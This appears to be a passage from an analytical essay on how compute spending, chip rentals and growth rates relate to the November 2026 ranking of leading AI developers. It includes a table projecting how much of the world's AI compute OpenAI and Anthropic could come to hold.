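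Anthropic's compute spending rose by about 75% in the third quarter, so a shortage of chips probably wasn't the main cause of the slowdown. If customers had been waiting for capacity, sales should have risen along with spending. OpenAI's business grew 70% in the same quarter, according to its finance chief. These figures suggest that extra compute raises sales a lot when customers are already waiting, as in the spring, and much less when they are starting to prefer another company's model.

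### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Nearly every one of the five companies used a different method of getting compute, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of everything else about the company. Google and Meta are the closest to a matched pair because both labs use a parent company's computing fleet, but in November one was near the top and the other was far behind.

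Total compute may also be the wrong measure, because a developer improves its models with the part it uses for research. Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into research in 2025, and OpenAI about half. If they divided their year-end fleets the same way, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100e for research, or 80% of OpenAI's roughly 900,000, a smaller gap than in total compute. Epoch AI's rough guess for DeepMind is around a million, which would put it ahead of both. Meta and SpaceXAI haven't published anything that would allow a similar estimate, so nobody can rank all five by research compute.

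Good models also bring in money that pays for compute. Suppose two developers start with the same number of chips, and one finds a better training method. Its model sells well, and it uses the revenue to rent more chips. Someone comparing the two companies a year later might credit the extra chips for a lead that began with the training method.

Growth in compute during 2025 fits the November ranking better than fleet size does. Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold that year, OpenAI's 4.5-fold, Meta's 4.0-fold, DeepMind's 3.8-fold and xAI's threefold. The developer whose compute grew faster had the better model in eight of the ten pairs and the worse model in one. But one would expect this whether compute leads to success or success leads to compute. Testing several measures on only five companies will also probably turn up one that fits.

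The order of events helps a little in comparing the cases. Much of Anthropic's money came before its compute. Its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while its capacity probably grew by less than a third, and it signed its largest contracts afterwards. xAI, by contrast, built Colossus when it had hardly any revenue and then released competitive models.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would overtake OpenAI's around the end of 2027.

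The compute gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was probably already shrinking when Anthropic trained Fable 5.2. If Anthropic spends at least as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, its compute bill for the year will be at least $28 billion, or 57% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned, up from 42% in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5–6 GW by the end of the year. A comparison that uses compute from December 2025 therefore leaves out much of the capacity used for the models of November 2026.

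Differences in staff and focus could easily be as important. Meta rebuilt its research team in the middle of the period, and Google replaced the head of DeepMind. Anthropic concentrated on coding, which companies turned out to be willing to pay a lot for. A developer that made the same choice with fewer chips might also have done well.

Delays unrelated to a developer's skill would be better evidence. For example, when overheating racks held up many GB200 systems in early 2025, some developers may have waited longer than others through no fault of their own. If each company published when its chips started running and how many it used for experiments, outsiders could check whether research slowed at the companies that waited longest.

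### How renting weakens the advantage of buying early

Buying computing power early gives a developer an advantage only until its competitors can get similar capacity. In 2026 they often could. Anthropic rented most of the capacity it lacked from SpaceX, which had built it for Grok. Smaller companies can rent capacity too. Reflection AI, a startup that develops models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. That would rent about 45,000 to 65,000 H100e at the prices Anthropic and Google pay, or around half the size of xAI's first cluster.

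With a working rental market, a developer that waited to buy compute can still get it, but at a higher price. The premium Anthropic paid in the third quarter of 2026 was at most about a tenth of its revenue, by the earlier estimate. A late buyer also spends months short of compute before it finds a seller. If many customers left Anthropic during its shortage, that delay cost it more than the premium did.

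There was also a lot of capacity outside the leading developers. The table's middle estimates for those developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12–16 million were operating worldwide, depending on how long installation took, so everyone else had about 6–10 million. Much of that was used for recommender systems, image generation and smaller developers' models, but a company with enough money could outbid some of those users when their contracts ended.

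Anthropic was able to get a large amount of computing power at once partly because a competitor was doing badly. SpaceX had a large block of installed chips but few paying Grok users. Meta, which discussed a lease with Anthropic, also had weak models. If Grok had sold as well as Claude, SpaceX would have needed Colossus for itself, and Anthropic would have had to look for smaller amounts from many suppliers when half the providers had no H100s left.

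### When there would be little left to rent

The capacity outside the leading companies could run out. In May 2026, Epoch AI considered what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their fleets each year while the world's total tripled. Their combined share after t years would be

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The last column of the table assumes the two companies are the same size. It gives the share of everyone else's chips that one of them would have to rent to double its fleet.

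| Years | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else | Part of everyone else's chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 13% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% | 28% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 45% |
| 4 | 63% | 37% | 86% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | more than all of them |

At the start, a developer that had bought too little could double its fleet by renting about an eighth of the chips outside the two leading companies. After three years, it would need almost half of them. After five years, it couldn't double its fleet unless it rented from the other leader, which would probably need its chips to compete.

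Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the date depends heavily on the growth rates. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled theirs every year, their share would reach about 80% in three years instead of five. If they grew only as fast as the world's total, their share would stay at 20% and plenty of capacity would remain. If Google, Meta and SpaceX also grew faster than the world's total, the remaining capacity would run out sooner.

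Even before then, late buyers could find it harder to rent computing power. Owners may refuse to rent to a competitor, and SpaceX can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Demand could also rise everywhere at once, as it did in early 2026, when customers had booked months of new capacity in advance. In either case, an early contract would protect a developer even though others owned most of the world's chips.

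Once the leaders use most of the world's computing power, theirs can't grow faster than the total for long. Epoch AI estimates that they could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry's capital spending more than doubled every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, so Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Without that acceleration, the leaders' compute could still grow, because companies would keep adding chips and chips would keep improving.

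A developer that wanted to grow faster than its competitors would then have to reserve new chips before they did, possibly before the factory to make them existed. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so a developer that underestimated its needs could wait much longer than Anthropic did in 2026.
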